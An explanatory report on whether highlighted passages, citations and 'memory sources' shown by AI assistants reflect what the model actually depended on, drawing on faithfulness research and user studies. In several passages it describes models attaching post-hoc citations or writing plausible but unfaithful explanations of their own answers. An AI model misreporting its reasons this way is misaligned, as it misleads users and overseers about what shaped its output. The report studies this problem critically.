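# Do highlighted input passages in AI assistants' explanations show what the model used?

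## What do plausible and faithful mean for a highlighted passage?

A highlight is a part of an input text that a system shows to a person as the reason for its output. Researchers judge highlights by two separate qualities. Plausibility is how convincing people find a highlight as a reason for the output, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the output depended on. Researchers in natural language processing (software that handles human language) worked on highlights, which many papers call rationales, for years before AI assistants became common. A typical case was a program that sorted product reviews into positive and negative and marked words in each review as the reason for its label. AI assistants now show something similar when a line beside an answer quotes the user's earlier words, a past chat or a document.

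In an invented conversation, someone who wants a laptop tells an AI assistant four things: "I travel a lot for work" (u1), "rather small and portable" (u2), "up to £800" (u3) and "I edit some video" (u4). The assistant recommends a laptop with a 14-inch screen and shows the line "Based on: 'rather small and portable'" under the recommendation.

The buyer can take three claims from that line. The first is that the quoted words support the recommendation, since a 14-inch laptop is fairly small and easy to carry. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts. The second is that the words were present in the model's input when it produced the answer, which anyone with access to the full input can check. The third, which "based on" most directly suggests, is that the recommendation depended on those words, so that without them it would have been different or at least less likely, and this can't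 be checked by reading the texts.

Even "dependence" can be read in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, listed claims that people could reasonably attach to a highlighted text and sorted them into two groups. On the "evidencing" reading, the highlight supports a decision that may also have had other grounds, while on the "summarizing" reading, it contains everything that informed the decision. The buyer cannot tell from "Based on" which reading to adopt. The laptop line can be true as evidence but false as a summary if the £800 limit also shaped the choice, because "rather small and portable" was then only part of the reason.

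### From context to answer

A language model takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The Stanford teaching material *Transformers and Large Language Models* gives the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:". The model gives "Charles" a high probability and, once "Charles" has been added to the text, does the same for "Darwin". An assistant's answer is produced in the same way, with each new token added to the text before the model computes the next.

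A model's answer starts from the context, which consists of instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories and retrieved passages. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the context as a kind of working memory, distinct from the large body of text on which the company trained the model. Training also shapes the weights, the numbers that define the model. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls what a model can state from its weights alone parametric memory. An answer can draw on both the context and parametric memory, and nothing in its wording shows which one the model used.

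Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, a method for tracing answers back to passages, write the probability of a whole answer R, given a context C and a query Q, as a product over its tokens:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

All four of the buyer's utterances go into every factor of this product, but that does not establish that any given utterance made a difference. Ablation tests this by removing a passage from the context and recomputing the probability of the same answer. Suppose the 14-inch recommendation has a probability of 0.60 after the full conversation. If removing "rather small and portable" lowers it to 0.05, the answer depended heavily on those words, whereas a fall to 0.58 would mean it hardly depended on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the drop as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities,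 which is about 2.5 for the fall to 0.05 and about 0.03 for the fall to 0.58.

A small drop may mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the same information is available elsewhere. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) use the example of a documentation page that correctly states which version of a programming library supports a certain command. If the model already has this fact in its weights, removing the page changes little, even though the page supports the answer. They distinguish whether the *text* of a passage contributes from whether the *knowledge* in it does. Ablation measures dependence on the text. The weights are very unlikely to contain one buyer's wish for a small laptop, but they may well contain a general tendency to recommend 14-inch laptops to people with £800.

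Citation correctness is whether a cited passage supports the statement it is attached to. If an assistant writes that the laptop weighs 1.3 kilograms and cites a shop's page, the citation is correct when the page gives that weight. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that support does not depend on the model. If a different model had produced the same sentence, the same sources would support it. Correctness is therefore comparatively easy to check, but it cannot show what a particular model did.

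A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited passage when it produced the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its weights and then attached a document that happened to fit, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The sentence and the citation look the same in both cases.

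Their formal definition requires a faithful citation to be correct as well as causal. For highlights, it seems better to keep the two requirements apart, because a passage can drive an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe such a case, in which a model misreads a fact in its context and produces a false statement. The misread passage caused the statement, but nothing in the context supports it. If the assistant misread "up to £800" and recommended a laptop for £1,800, the buyer would want to see the budget line highlighted.

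Some authors use "answer faithfulness" for what this report calls citation correctness, as Wallat and colleagues note. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that work on hallucinations uses "faithfulness" for agreement between the output and the user's input. An assistant's output can agree perfectly with the input even if its highlights don't show what it used.

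### Two criteria, and why people cannot measure one of them

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Much later work uses these definitions. The distinction is older than the paper, but Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept blurring it, often without saying which quality they had tested. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge believes in reasons that played no part in the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst outcome.

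Language models make that outcome easier to reach. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) apply the two definitions to explanations that a language model writes about its own answers, including lists of the input words it presents as important. They argue that training on human text and human feedback makes models good at producing reasons that sound right, and that demand for friendly interfaces pushes models further in that direction, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. The same concern applies to self-citations, which the model writes as part of its answer. If the model writes the "Based on" line, it can make the quotation fit using the same skill that makes the recommendation read well.

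Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing a highlighted passage by asking people whether it gives the model's real reason. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and need no explanation. Other people can only report whether the reason sounds good, so the answers measure plausibility. Ratings of perceived transparency also measure plausibility, because they record how well users think a system showed or explained why it gave its output.

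Another common method compares highlights with "gold" highlights, passages that human annotators marked as the justification for the right answer. If ten people were asked which of the buyer's utterances justify a 14-inch laptop, most would presumably pick "rather small and portable", and some would pick the mention of travel. Their choices show what a sensible shop assistant would go by, not what the model used. The method fails completely when the model is wrong. If the assistant recommends a 17-inch gaming machine, people can mark the words that count against it, but their markings don't show what caused the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation has to work for wrong outputs just as it does for right ones.

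Later evidence supports them. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) analyzed human-made highlights in six datasets and found that both these highlights and the automatic measures researchers use in their place can fail as standards. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared highlights made of single words, word pairs and pairs of longer phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most properties. But agreement with human annotators was in tension with comprehensiveness, which is how far the output's probability falls when the highlighted text is removed, so highlights that people rated better did not reliably give a better account of the model.

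The argument against human judges has a gap. Researchers can construct tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have taken, so they know part of the truth without understanding the whole model. Sun mentions such work on models' written reasoning, but notes that what counts as the truth depends on how the particular task was constructed. An ordinary conversation about laptops isn't constructed this way, so the output doesn't reveal the model's intermediate steps.

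### Useful highlights that are false

Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to question whether it is enough for highlights to help people. They imagine a system that colours parts of its input to mark them as important. It colours random content words (the nouns and verbs that carry meaning) when its output is correct, and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong.

A user accepts an output when "portable" is coloured, because the word looks like a reason, and rejects it when a comma is coloured, because a comma doesn't. Suppose 70 of the system's 100 outputs are correct. A user who accepts everything without seeing highlights judges 70 outputs correctly, while a user who follows the highlights judges all 100 correctly. A user study would therefore find the highlights very helpful, even though the system picked the coloured words at random and each highlight gave the user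 false information about what the model relied on. The highlights helped because they indicated whether the output was correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this case is extreme, and one may object that a system able to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones would simply correct the wrong ones. But their argument needs only some correlation between good-looking highlights and correct outputs, which is enough to improve users' results. Such a correlation could easily arise in the laptop conversation, where a buyer who states clear wishes gets a better recommendation and neater quotations than a buyer who is vague. People could learn to trust the neat quotations, and get better results by doing so, even if no quotation ever affected the recommendation.

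Sun distinguishes a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Utility is valuable, and for some products it may be all that matters, but it is not a substitute for faithfulness.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

If people cannot judge whether a highlight is faithful, the measure has to come from the model's behaviour or inner workings. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and found that they rest on three assumptions about what faithfulness is. They describe these assumptions without endorsing them.

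The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. For example, if two assistants would recommend the same laptop as each other in every possible conversation, but the method highlights the user's mention of travel for one and the wish for portability for the other, the method is unfaithful under this assumption. The assumption also implies that an explanation which can itself make decisions, such as a short list of rules, must make the same decisions as the model. The "only if" is the weak part of the assumption, because different reasoning can produce the same answers, as when one pupil multiplies by repeated addition and another has memorized the tables.

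The *prediction assumption* is a related condition for a single model. When two inputs are nearly alike, the model's outputs for them should match closely if it reasoned about both in much the same way, and only then. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations change while input and output stay nearly the same. For example, if the buyer writes "quite small and portable" instead of "rather small and portable", and the assistant recommends the same laptop but the line now reads "up to £800", something is wrong with the line. The test is harder to apply to text than to images because words can't be changed in tiny steps, and replacing one word can alter the meaning.

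Both assumptions are mainly useful for showing that a method is unfaithful, because one counterexample is enough to do that. Showing that a method is faithful would require checking a vast number of inputs.

The *linearity assumption*, which matters most for the laptop line, is that some parts of the input are more important than others and that their contributions are independent. A selection of words can be a faithful explanation only if this assumption is true. Deletion tests such as comprehensiveness and its counterpart, sufficiency, rely on it. Sufficiency is the fall in the output's probability when only the highlighted text is kept. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for highlights, used both tests.

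Jacovi and Goldberg call the criticism of this assumption justified, and the laptop conversation shows why. "I travel a lot for work" and "rather small and portable" both favor a portable laptop. Suppose the recommendation's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.58 without the wish for portability, to 0.57 without the travel, and to 0.10 without both. The two separate drops add up to only 0.05, but deleting both passages lowers the probability by 0.50. It is therefore unclear whether the line that quotes one of them is faithful, since deleting that passage alone makes almost no difference, yet the recommendation depends on the pair.

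### Degrees of faithfulness

Cases like this are one reason to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Jacovi and Goldberg give the more general reason that an explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it leaves things out, and for some input the omission will matter. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will therefore always find one. By 2020 researchers had produced a series of such refutations, which Jacovi and Goldberg considered unproductive because they saw a strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn".

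They asked instead for measures of how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, and even with the same model and task, it might be reliable only for some inputs. An assistant's "Based on" lines, for example, could be reliable when a buyer has stated a single wish but misleading when several wishes overlap. Knowing that would help a designer more than a verdict on highlights in general.

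Researchers still take this view. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about a technique for putting a model's internal activity into words, explicitly adopts it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It requires a faithful explanation to meet four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Even under this standard, an incomplete explanation may be informative.

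Jacovi and Goldberg could not offer a way to measure faithfulness by degree, and they left that as a challenge to the field. Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers rely on substitute measures that capture different aspects of it, and in Sun's experiments on written reasoning, an improvement on one measure did not consistently carry over to the others. Without an agreed scale, calling an explanation "fairly faithful" means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

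The extremes are still clear enough to tell apart. The table classifies four versions of the laptop recommendation and gives the result of a deletion test for each. The buyer sees the same line in both plausible cases.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Plausible** | Based on: "rather small and portable". Without these words the assistant recommends a 16-inch laptop, which suits video editing better. | Based on: "rather small and portable". Without these words the assistant recommends the same laptop, as it does to nearly everyone who names a limit of £800. |
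| **Implausible** | Based on: "I edit some video". The buyer would expect video editing to call for a bigger screen. Yet without this sentence the assistant recommends a different laptop, because its training texts often mention this one together with video editing. | Based on: "up to". The two words explain nothing to the buyer, and without them the recommendation stays the same. |

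## What do assistants show today, and where do the shown passages come from?

Depending on the product and its settings, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can search old chats, use stored memories or look things up in the user's email and files. All three now show users some of this material with the answer. They mostly point to a whole item, such as a chat or an email, whereas the laptop line quoted a few words.

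### ChatGPT's memory sources

In January 2026, OpenAI improved ChatGPT's search through old chats and promised paying users that "any past chat used to answer your question now appears as a source" (release note quoted in Business Today, 2026).

On 5 May, OpenAI extended the feature but made a weaker promise about what it shows. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the launch post for a new default model, introduced "memory sources". Users can see context that ChatGPT used for a personalized answer, such as saved memories or past chats, and can delete or correct what is out of date. But OpenAI said the sources may not show every factor that shaped an answer, and may include some of the most relevant chats "instead of all the past chats it searched and referenced". Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, published the same day, described the feature as showing "some of the context".

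OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's list of sources may leave out something that mattered, but not that it may include something that didn't. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, repeats this warning and describes the listed items as information that "contributed to personalization". They can be past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user has written), files or connected emails. In May OpenAI said it would make the list more comprehensive over time, but its *ChatGPT release notes* up to 30 October 2026 record no change to the warning. They do record that, since September, users who connect Box, Dropbox or SharePoint can also follow citations from an answer back to the file.

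### Gemini and Claude

Google promised less from the start. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 14 January that Gemini could draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. Google said Gemini "will try to reference or explain the information it used", and that the user can ask if it doesn't. In Woodward's example, Gemini suggested all-weather tires for the family minivan and referred to road trips to Oklahoma it had found in Google Photos. Google uses the same "will try" wording on its product page.

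Google's AI search gives more detail than ChatGPT, which lists sources under the whole answer. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Google's search puts small app icons beside parts of an answer, and tapping one opens the specific email, photo, video or search behind that part. On 23 November, Stein (2026) announced in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* that users could also connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to this search.

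Earlier that month the Gemini app gained a "Memory summary". Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, describes it as a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from the user's conversations, and Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, explains how to remove details from it. The summary doesn't show which of the stored details affected a particular answer.

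According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each search of a user's old chats appears in the conversation as a tool call, a request from the model to another program. When Claude refers to previous conversations, citations link to the original chats. Anthropic gives no warning like OpenAI's about missing factors.

Anthropic also offers developers a feature called Citations, launched in January 2025, which comes closest of these products to the laptop line. It splits the supplied documents into sentences, and Claude's answer cites the sentences that support each statement.

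The three companies explain in some detail how their assistants find personal material, but say much less about how the software chooses what to show. They have not disclosed how OpenAI's memory sources, Google Gemini's references or the links to old chats in Anthropic's Claude are produced. VentureBeat's reporter called memory sources "model-reported context", which would mean that the model itself lists them, but OpenAI has not confirmed this interpretation.

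### In the context, or used?

Suppose the laptop buyer has 300 old chats. The assistant's search returns six of them, the software puts those six into the context, and the recommendation would have been different without one of them. With a precise label, a line under the answer could truthfully list the 300 chats that were available, the six the model received, or the one the answer depended on, but the label "sources" fits all three.

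OpenAI's wording varies. In its launch post, it promises to show the context that ChatGPT "used", while its June release notes refer to memories that ChatGPT "may use". The help page's "contributed" is the strongest of these terms, because it implies that a chat changed the answer.

A model can process a passage without the passage changing its answer. For example, the search might have returned one of the six chats, about a printer, because it contained the word "laptop". The model would have processed that chat, but it would have recommended the same laptop without it.

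A detail about the user can have a large effect on an answer even when it has little bearing on the question. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical account of the Gemini feature, describes this fault, which Google calls "tunnel vision". A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. A user who asks what socks to buy gets only running socks, because they have a marathon coming up. A list of the chats most relevant to the question could therefore leave out the one that skewed the answer, which is the one the user would most want to find. OpenAI has not explained whether "most relevant" in its caveat means closest to the question or most influential on the answer.

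### Five ways to produce a shown passage

The simplest method is to log each passage that the software retrieves and puts into the context, and to display the log in the interface. Claude's visible tool calls are such a log, at least of the searches. Companies that build their own systems around a language model often keep similar logs, and VentureBeat warns that these may conflict with the sources ChatGPT lists.

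A correct log proves that the model was given a passage, but not that the passage affected the answer. If the log covers the entire context and a passage isn't in it, the passage wasn't in the model's input when it answered. A log of searches alone can't show this, because custom instructions and stored memories may reach the model without a search.

The time of each retrieval matters too, because each token can depend only on text that was already there. According to the release notes for 7 October 2026, GPT-6 can begin its answer in ChatGPT while it is still using tools, and add further findings later. If the assistant retrieves a chat after it has named a laptop, that chat can't have influenced the choice, but a log without retrieval times would still list it with everything else.

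In self-citation, the model chooses which passages to cite. Typically, a developer numbers the passages in the context and instructs the model to put the right number after each statement. The model generates these numbers in the same way as the rest of its answer, so it can write a number that belongs to no passage. Software can prevent this by accepting only valid references and copying the quoted words from the stored document, as Anthropic's Citations feature does. The reader then knows that the quotation is genuine and that the document was in the context, but not whether the model relied on it. Wallat and colleagues concluded in the 2025 version of their paper that such citations may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be, and many in their experiments were not.

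Assistants also give reasons in their own sentences. A sample answer about tea shops in OpenAI's launch post begins by mentioning that the user often goes to a certain tea house and seems to prefer less sugary drinks. The model wrote that explanation as part of the recommendation. Google advises users to ask Gemini when it gives no reference, but the resulting explanation is weaker because the model generates it as a new answer after the recommendation is complete, presumably with the recommendation in its context. This explanation can be accurate, but the model could also produce a convincing one by looking for whatever fits the recommendation.

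Matching relies entirely on that kind of search. The software takes each statement in the finished answer and looks for a passage that matches it. One way is to measure similarity. The software converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists, and picks the passage whose list is closest to the statement's. Another way is to test for entailment, where a second model judges whether the passage implies the statement. For "this 14-inch laptop is easy to carry", similarity would probably select "rather small and portable".

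Wallat and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the model answers without seeing any documents, and the software searches for support afterwards. In the other, the model sees documents before answering, but the software finds the citations through a second, independent search. They call both versions unfaithful by design. A matched passage may be one the answer depended on, but the method can't detect this. Its only inputs are the answer and the candidate passages, so it would pick the same quotation however the model had produced the answer. It can guarantee only that the passage resembles the answer or, if the entailment judgment is right, that the passage supports it (citation correctness).

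Matching can still suggest where an answer came from when the content is very hard to guess. Woodward asked Gemini for the minivan's license plate, and it took the seven-digit number from a picture in Google Photos. A model is very unlikely to produce such a number by chance, so a photo that shows it is a good candidate for the source. But if an email in the same account also contains the plate, matching can't show which of the two the model used. Matching also doesn't help when an assistant recommends a 14-inch laptop, because it might recommend one to almost anyone.

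The fourth method, ablation, removes each passage in turn and shows those whose removal made the most difference to the answer. This establishes dependence for that particular answer and removal, subject to the problem of overlapping passages, like the buyer's two remarks about portability. It also takes more computation, because testing six chats one at a time requires at least six further computations. None of the three companies claims to select its displayed sources this way.

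Users can try a crude version of this test. Gemini has an option to regenerate an answer without personalization, and ChatGPT users can repeat a question in an unpersonalized temporary chat. If the new answer recommends the same laptop, the personal material probably made little difference to the choice. If it recommends another, the cause may be any of the old chats or emails, since all of them were removed at once. The change may also be due to chance, since assistants usually choose among likely tokens with some randomness. The test can also leave some personal material in place. According to a Google help page, if someone turns Personal Intelligence off in the middle of a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat, so an earlier answer that mentions the marathon would keep it in the context.

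The last method changes how the system finds its answer. The assistant turns the user's words into an explicit search filter, so that "up to £800" becomes a maximum price of 800 in a search of a shop's database. The program discards every laptop above that price, and the interface shows "up to £800" beside the results. If the program applies the filter to every candidate, no laptop listed above £800 can appear, even if the language model would otherwise have recommended one.

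That certainty covers little beyond the filter itself. A model may still have to translate the buyer's words into a filter, and it may turn "rather small" into a screen of at most 14 inches when the buyer would have accepted 15. If the interface displays the filter, the buyer can notice and correct this. The filter also doesn't explain why the assistant chose one laptop over the others that passed. It may not have affected the recommendation at all, because the assistant might have picked the same £650 laptop without a price limit.

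OpenAI says that when Memory is on, ChatGPT may use remembered details to write a web search, such as a location or dietary preference in a search for restaurants. The user's words then shape what the model receives. But a search query is less strict than a filter, because a search engine ranks pages by how well they match and may return a steakhouse for a query that contains "vegetarian".

### When the model receives a digest

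All five methods become harder to interpret when the model never receives the user's original words. Suppose the laptop buyer once complained in a chat about carrying a heavy computer through three airports, and the assistant's memory system condensed this into "travels often, prefers light devices". When the buyer later asks for a laptop, the model receives only the note, but the interface links to the old chat.

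ChatGPT has worked partly in this way since April 2025. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that synthesizes a set of memories from many conversations. A much-expanded version began to roll out in June 2026. The process also revises memories as time passes. Once a planned trip to Singapore is over, for example, it rewrites the memory in the past tense, producing a sentence that appears in none of the user's chats.

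Users can inspect a memory summary, but it condenses the memory further. OpenAI calls it a high-level view and says that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So the old chat, the memory that the model receives, and the summary that the user reads can be three different texts. ChatGPT can also search old chats directly. When an old chat appears under an answer, OpenAI does not say whether the model received passages from it or only a memory that drew on it.

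Users may also be unaware of much of what the memory contains. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the AI had initiated. The entries often included psychological or personal information.

Gemini has a similar step, which Google calls "context packing". A user's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude larger than Gemini 3's million-token context, so the system finds and synthesizes suitable pieces for the model. Venkatachary mentions "summaries, excerpts and inferences used to help answer your prompts", and Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* says that the data Gemini draws on includes "insights" from the user's apps. These inferences can be wrong. In one of Google's own examples, the model may infer from a receipt in the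 user's email that the user enjoys heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. A link to the receipt would show a document that affected the answer, but not the mistaken inference on which the answer rested.

With a digest, an answer depends on an old chat only if the chat affected the memory and the memory affected the answer. Removing the memory from the context and running the model again tests only the memory's effect on the answer. To test both effects, one would have to remove the chat, rebuild the memory without it, and repeat the question.

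Deleting the chat that an assistant displays is no substitute. OpenAI warns that this may not delete a saved memory created from the chat. With Claude, the effect depends on the version of the memory system. The older version, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, rebuilds a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours and drops deleted conversations from it. The newer one saves separate topics while the user chats and keeps them even after the original conversation is deleted. A buyer could therefore delete the chat about the airports and still get recommendations for light laptops. The newer system lets users read and edit each topic. When an answer relies on memory, a link to the topic would show users something closer to what the model received than a link to the old chat does.

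## What do users conclude when an assistant quotes their words or cites a source?

In *What Did I Say Again?*, Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2024) studied a close counterpart to the laptop buyer's "Based on" line. They built a chat adviser for laptops that could quote people's answers back to them, and asked 135 people in the UK to imagine they needed to replace a broken laptop. The adviser asked about purpose, price, screen size, storage, working memory and battery life. It then recommended one of 3,638 laptops on Amazon, and each participant decided whether they would buy it.

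Everyone talked to the same adviser, but Schott and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the results page. An ordinary product page was shown to 47 people. Another 43 saw the page with the product details the adviser had asked about, such as the screen size, marked in colour. The remaining 45 saw the colour and a speech bubble beside each of these details. The bubble quoted the participant's answer after "You said" and added what the adviser had done with it. If someone had asked for a laptop that was "rather small and portable", the bubble continued, "So I searched for: 15 inches or less."

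The user's own words appeared only in the bubbles. The colour was on the product description, so it marked part of the adviser's output, not part of the input as a highlight does.

Schott and colleagues tested whether the bubbles raised perceived transparency, which is users' rating of how well a system explains itself. They measured it with the first four items in this table, and also asked about the purchase and the adviser. All figures are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

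| | No explanation | Colour only | Colour and "You said…" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The adviser "explained why the product was recommended to me" | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.96 |
| It gave information about "how my preferences were considered" | 3.30 | 3.42 | 4.13 |
| Ease of understanding why it recommended the product | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.38 |
| "I understood why the product was recommended to me" | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
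| Confidence in the decision | 3.79 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| Likelihood of buying the laptop | 3.19 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| The adviser helped to find a suitable product | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.89 |

The version with quotations scored significantly higher than both other versions on "explained why" and "how my preferences were considered". It was significantly easier to understand than the page without any explanation, but not than colour alone (p = 0.0527). The other four ratings did not differ significantly between versions, and colour alone made no significant difference to any rating.

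### What the ratings recorded

The largest gains were on items about whether the adviser gave an explanation. Some increase was almost certain, because the participants who saw explanations had just read several speech bubbles of them. More surprisingly, people who saw no explanation on the page still rated "explained why" 3.04 on average, about the middle of the scale. They may have been thinking of the conversation itself, since a tenth of all participants praised the suggestions and explanations the adviser gave while asking its questions.

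The average rating for "I understood why", which is closer to what an explanation is supposed to achieve, rose only from 4.00 to 4.29. Most people already thought they understood the recommendation without any help. In the version with quotations, 15% of people, mostly those who had given exact values, commented that the bubbles stated the obvious. A bubble showing that the adviser searched for 16 inches adds little for someone who asked for a 16-inch screen, but when someone asks for "rather small", only the bubble shows which sizes the adviser took that to mean. Schott and colleagues suggest that explaining only the vague answers may be enough.

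Each bubble combined a quotation with a search value, and no group saw either alone. The gain may therefore have come from the search value, such as "15 inches or less", rather than from the quoted words. A line such as "Based on: 'rather small and portable'" gives only the quotation, which may have been the less useful part.

The bubbles were also largely true by design. Two neural networks translated vague answers into ranges, and a program with fixed rules then discarded every laptop outside them. This is the search filter described earlier, with the user's words shown beside it. But the bubbles did not mention that when several laptops passed all the filters, the adviser recommended the one with the highest average customer rating. A participant whose answers left 40 laptops could read why the recommended one was among the 40, but not why it came first. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms,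 the bubbles were accurate as evidence but incomplete as a summary.

Schott and colleagues measured how users perceived the explanations. They did not test whether the recommendation depended on the quoted answers, for instance by withdrawing one and checking whether the recommendation changed. No participant saw a false bubble, one that quoted an answer the search had ignored. The results can therefore show that people rate a mostly true explanation as more transparent than no explanation, but not that they would have rated a false one lower.

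### An accurate explanation that confused people

Three of the same researchers later tested a newer laptop chatbot on seven people, who thought aloud as they used it (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026, *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*). In this chatbot, a language model handles the conversation, but an ordinary program ranks the laptops, giving each one penalties for departing from the buyer's requirements. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a chart and a written summary, and a further click shows the exact penalties the program computed.

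Few explanations are as faithful as a table of the numbers that produced the ranking. Some participants liked the table, and one called the ranking "clear". But the table also caused the most severe usability problem in the test, affecting four of the seven participants. The researchers rated this problem 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. One participant asked, "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" Another disliked the negative tone of the word "penalty" and found it misleading that a higher number meant a worse match.

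One participant was also confused because a laptop had been ranked lower for its storage, which they had never mentioned. The chatbot had inferred a storage requirement from the rest of the request, and the table correctly showed the effect. An explanation that quoted only the participant's words would have been easier to accept, but it would have hidden this inference. The study had seven participants and no comparison version, so it can't show how common such reactions are, but it does show that users can find an explanation baffling because it is accurate. A poor rating is therefore not evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

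### Being quoted from an earlier chat

When an assistant refers to an old conversation, people draw conclusions about the assistant as well as the answer. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023), Cox, Lee and Ooi had 169 people chat with a chatbot about dental flossing once a week for three weeks. From the second week, the chatbot mentioned the previous session only in general terms to some people, quoted others' words after "Last week you said", and paraphrased what the rest had said.

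By the third week, people whose words the chatbot had quoted or paraphrased rated it as more engaged and more intelligent than did people who got only general references. They were not significantly more eager to keep using it. Quotation also made people more worried that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information, though average concern stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Answers to the other five privacy questions did not clearly differ.

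Cox and colleagues then interviewed 15 of the participants. One, whose answers the chatbot had paraphrased, said that "at least the bot is listening to what I say". In the group with general references, one person felt that their answers didn't matter to the chatbot, and another kept sentences simple so that it could follow them. But the program was nearly the same in all three versions, which asked about the same topics in the same order and used the same software to interpret messages and choose replies.

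Another participant preferred exact quotation because it suggested that the chatbot had only stored the message and given it back, without processing it. The quotation did show that the chatbot had kept their words, but the software also analyzed people's messages in every version.

Exact quotation was technically simpler than paraphrase because the chatbot only had to copy the text. To paraphrase, it had to assign the answer to a category and insert a sentence the researchers had written for that category. Ten of the 15 people interviewed preferred paraphrase, often because it felt more natural, and five preferred quotation. Some of those who valued quotation didn't trust a chatbot to restate their words without losing nuance. Cox and colleagues did not ask about transparency, so their results can't be compared directly with the results for the laptop adviser.

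### Citations that do not fit

If people judge citations by their content, an irrelevant citation should not make them trust an answer more. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people, who each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Some participants got citations to web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got citations to pages picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

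In a study by Ding and colleagues, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. They write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their detailed results support this less firmly. They estimate that having citations added 0.39 points and that making them random took away 0.27. An answer with random citations was therefore only about 0.12 points ahead of an answer with none, a difference they did not test separately. They also treated some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

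Participants had to move the mouse over a citation to see its web address, and they did so for just under 10% of the answers with a citation (193 of 1,976). When people had checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the average without citations. Checking was associated with lower trust in general, but this doesn't show that checking reduced trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check.

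Even the relevant citations in this experiment were unfaithful. GPT-4 finished each answer before the software searched for pages to match it, so none of the cited pages was in its context. People still trusted the answers more when they came with these citations.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their plan in advance, on a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented.

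Ratings may also stay the same when people use sources in different ways. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short argumentative essay with the help of a chatbot that searched the web. The chatbot showed its sources in one of four ways: a folded list that opened at the press of a button, pop-up cards that appeared when the mouse was over a citation, a list at the foot of each answer, or a sidebar aligned with the text. People with the folded list opened sources 4.5 times on average and read them for 69 seconds in total, while people with the pop-up cards opened them 1.2 times and read for 23 seconds. Yet perceived transparency, trust and confidence did not differ significantly between the four displays.

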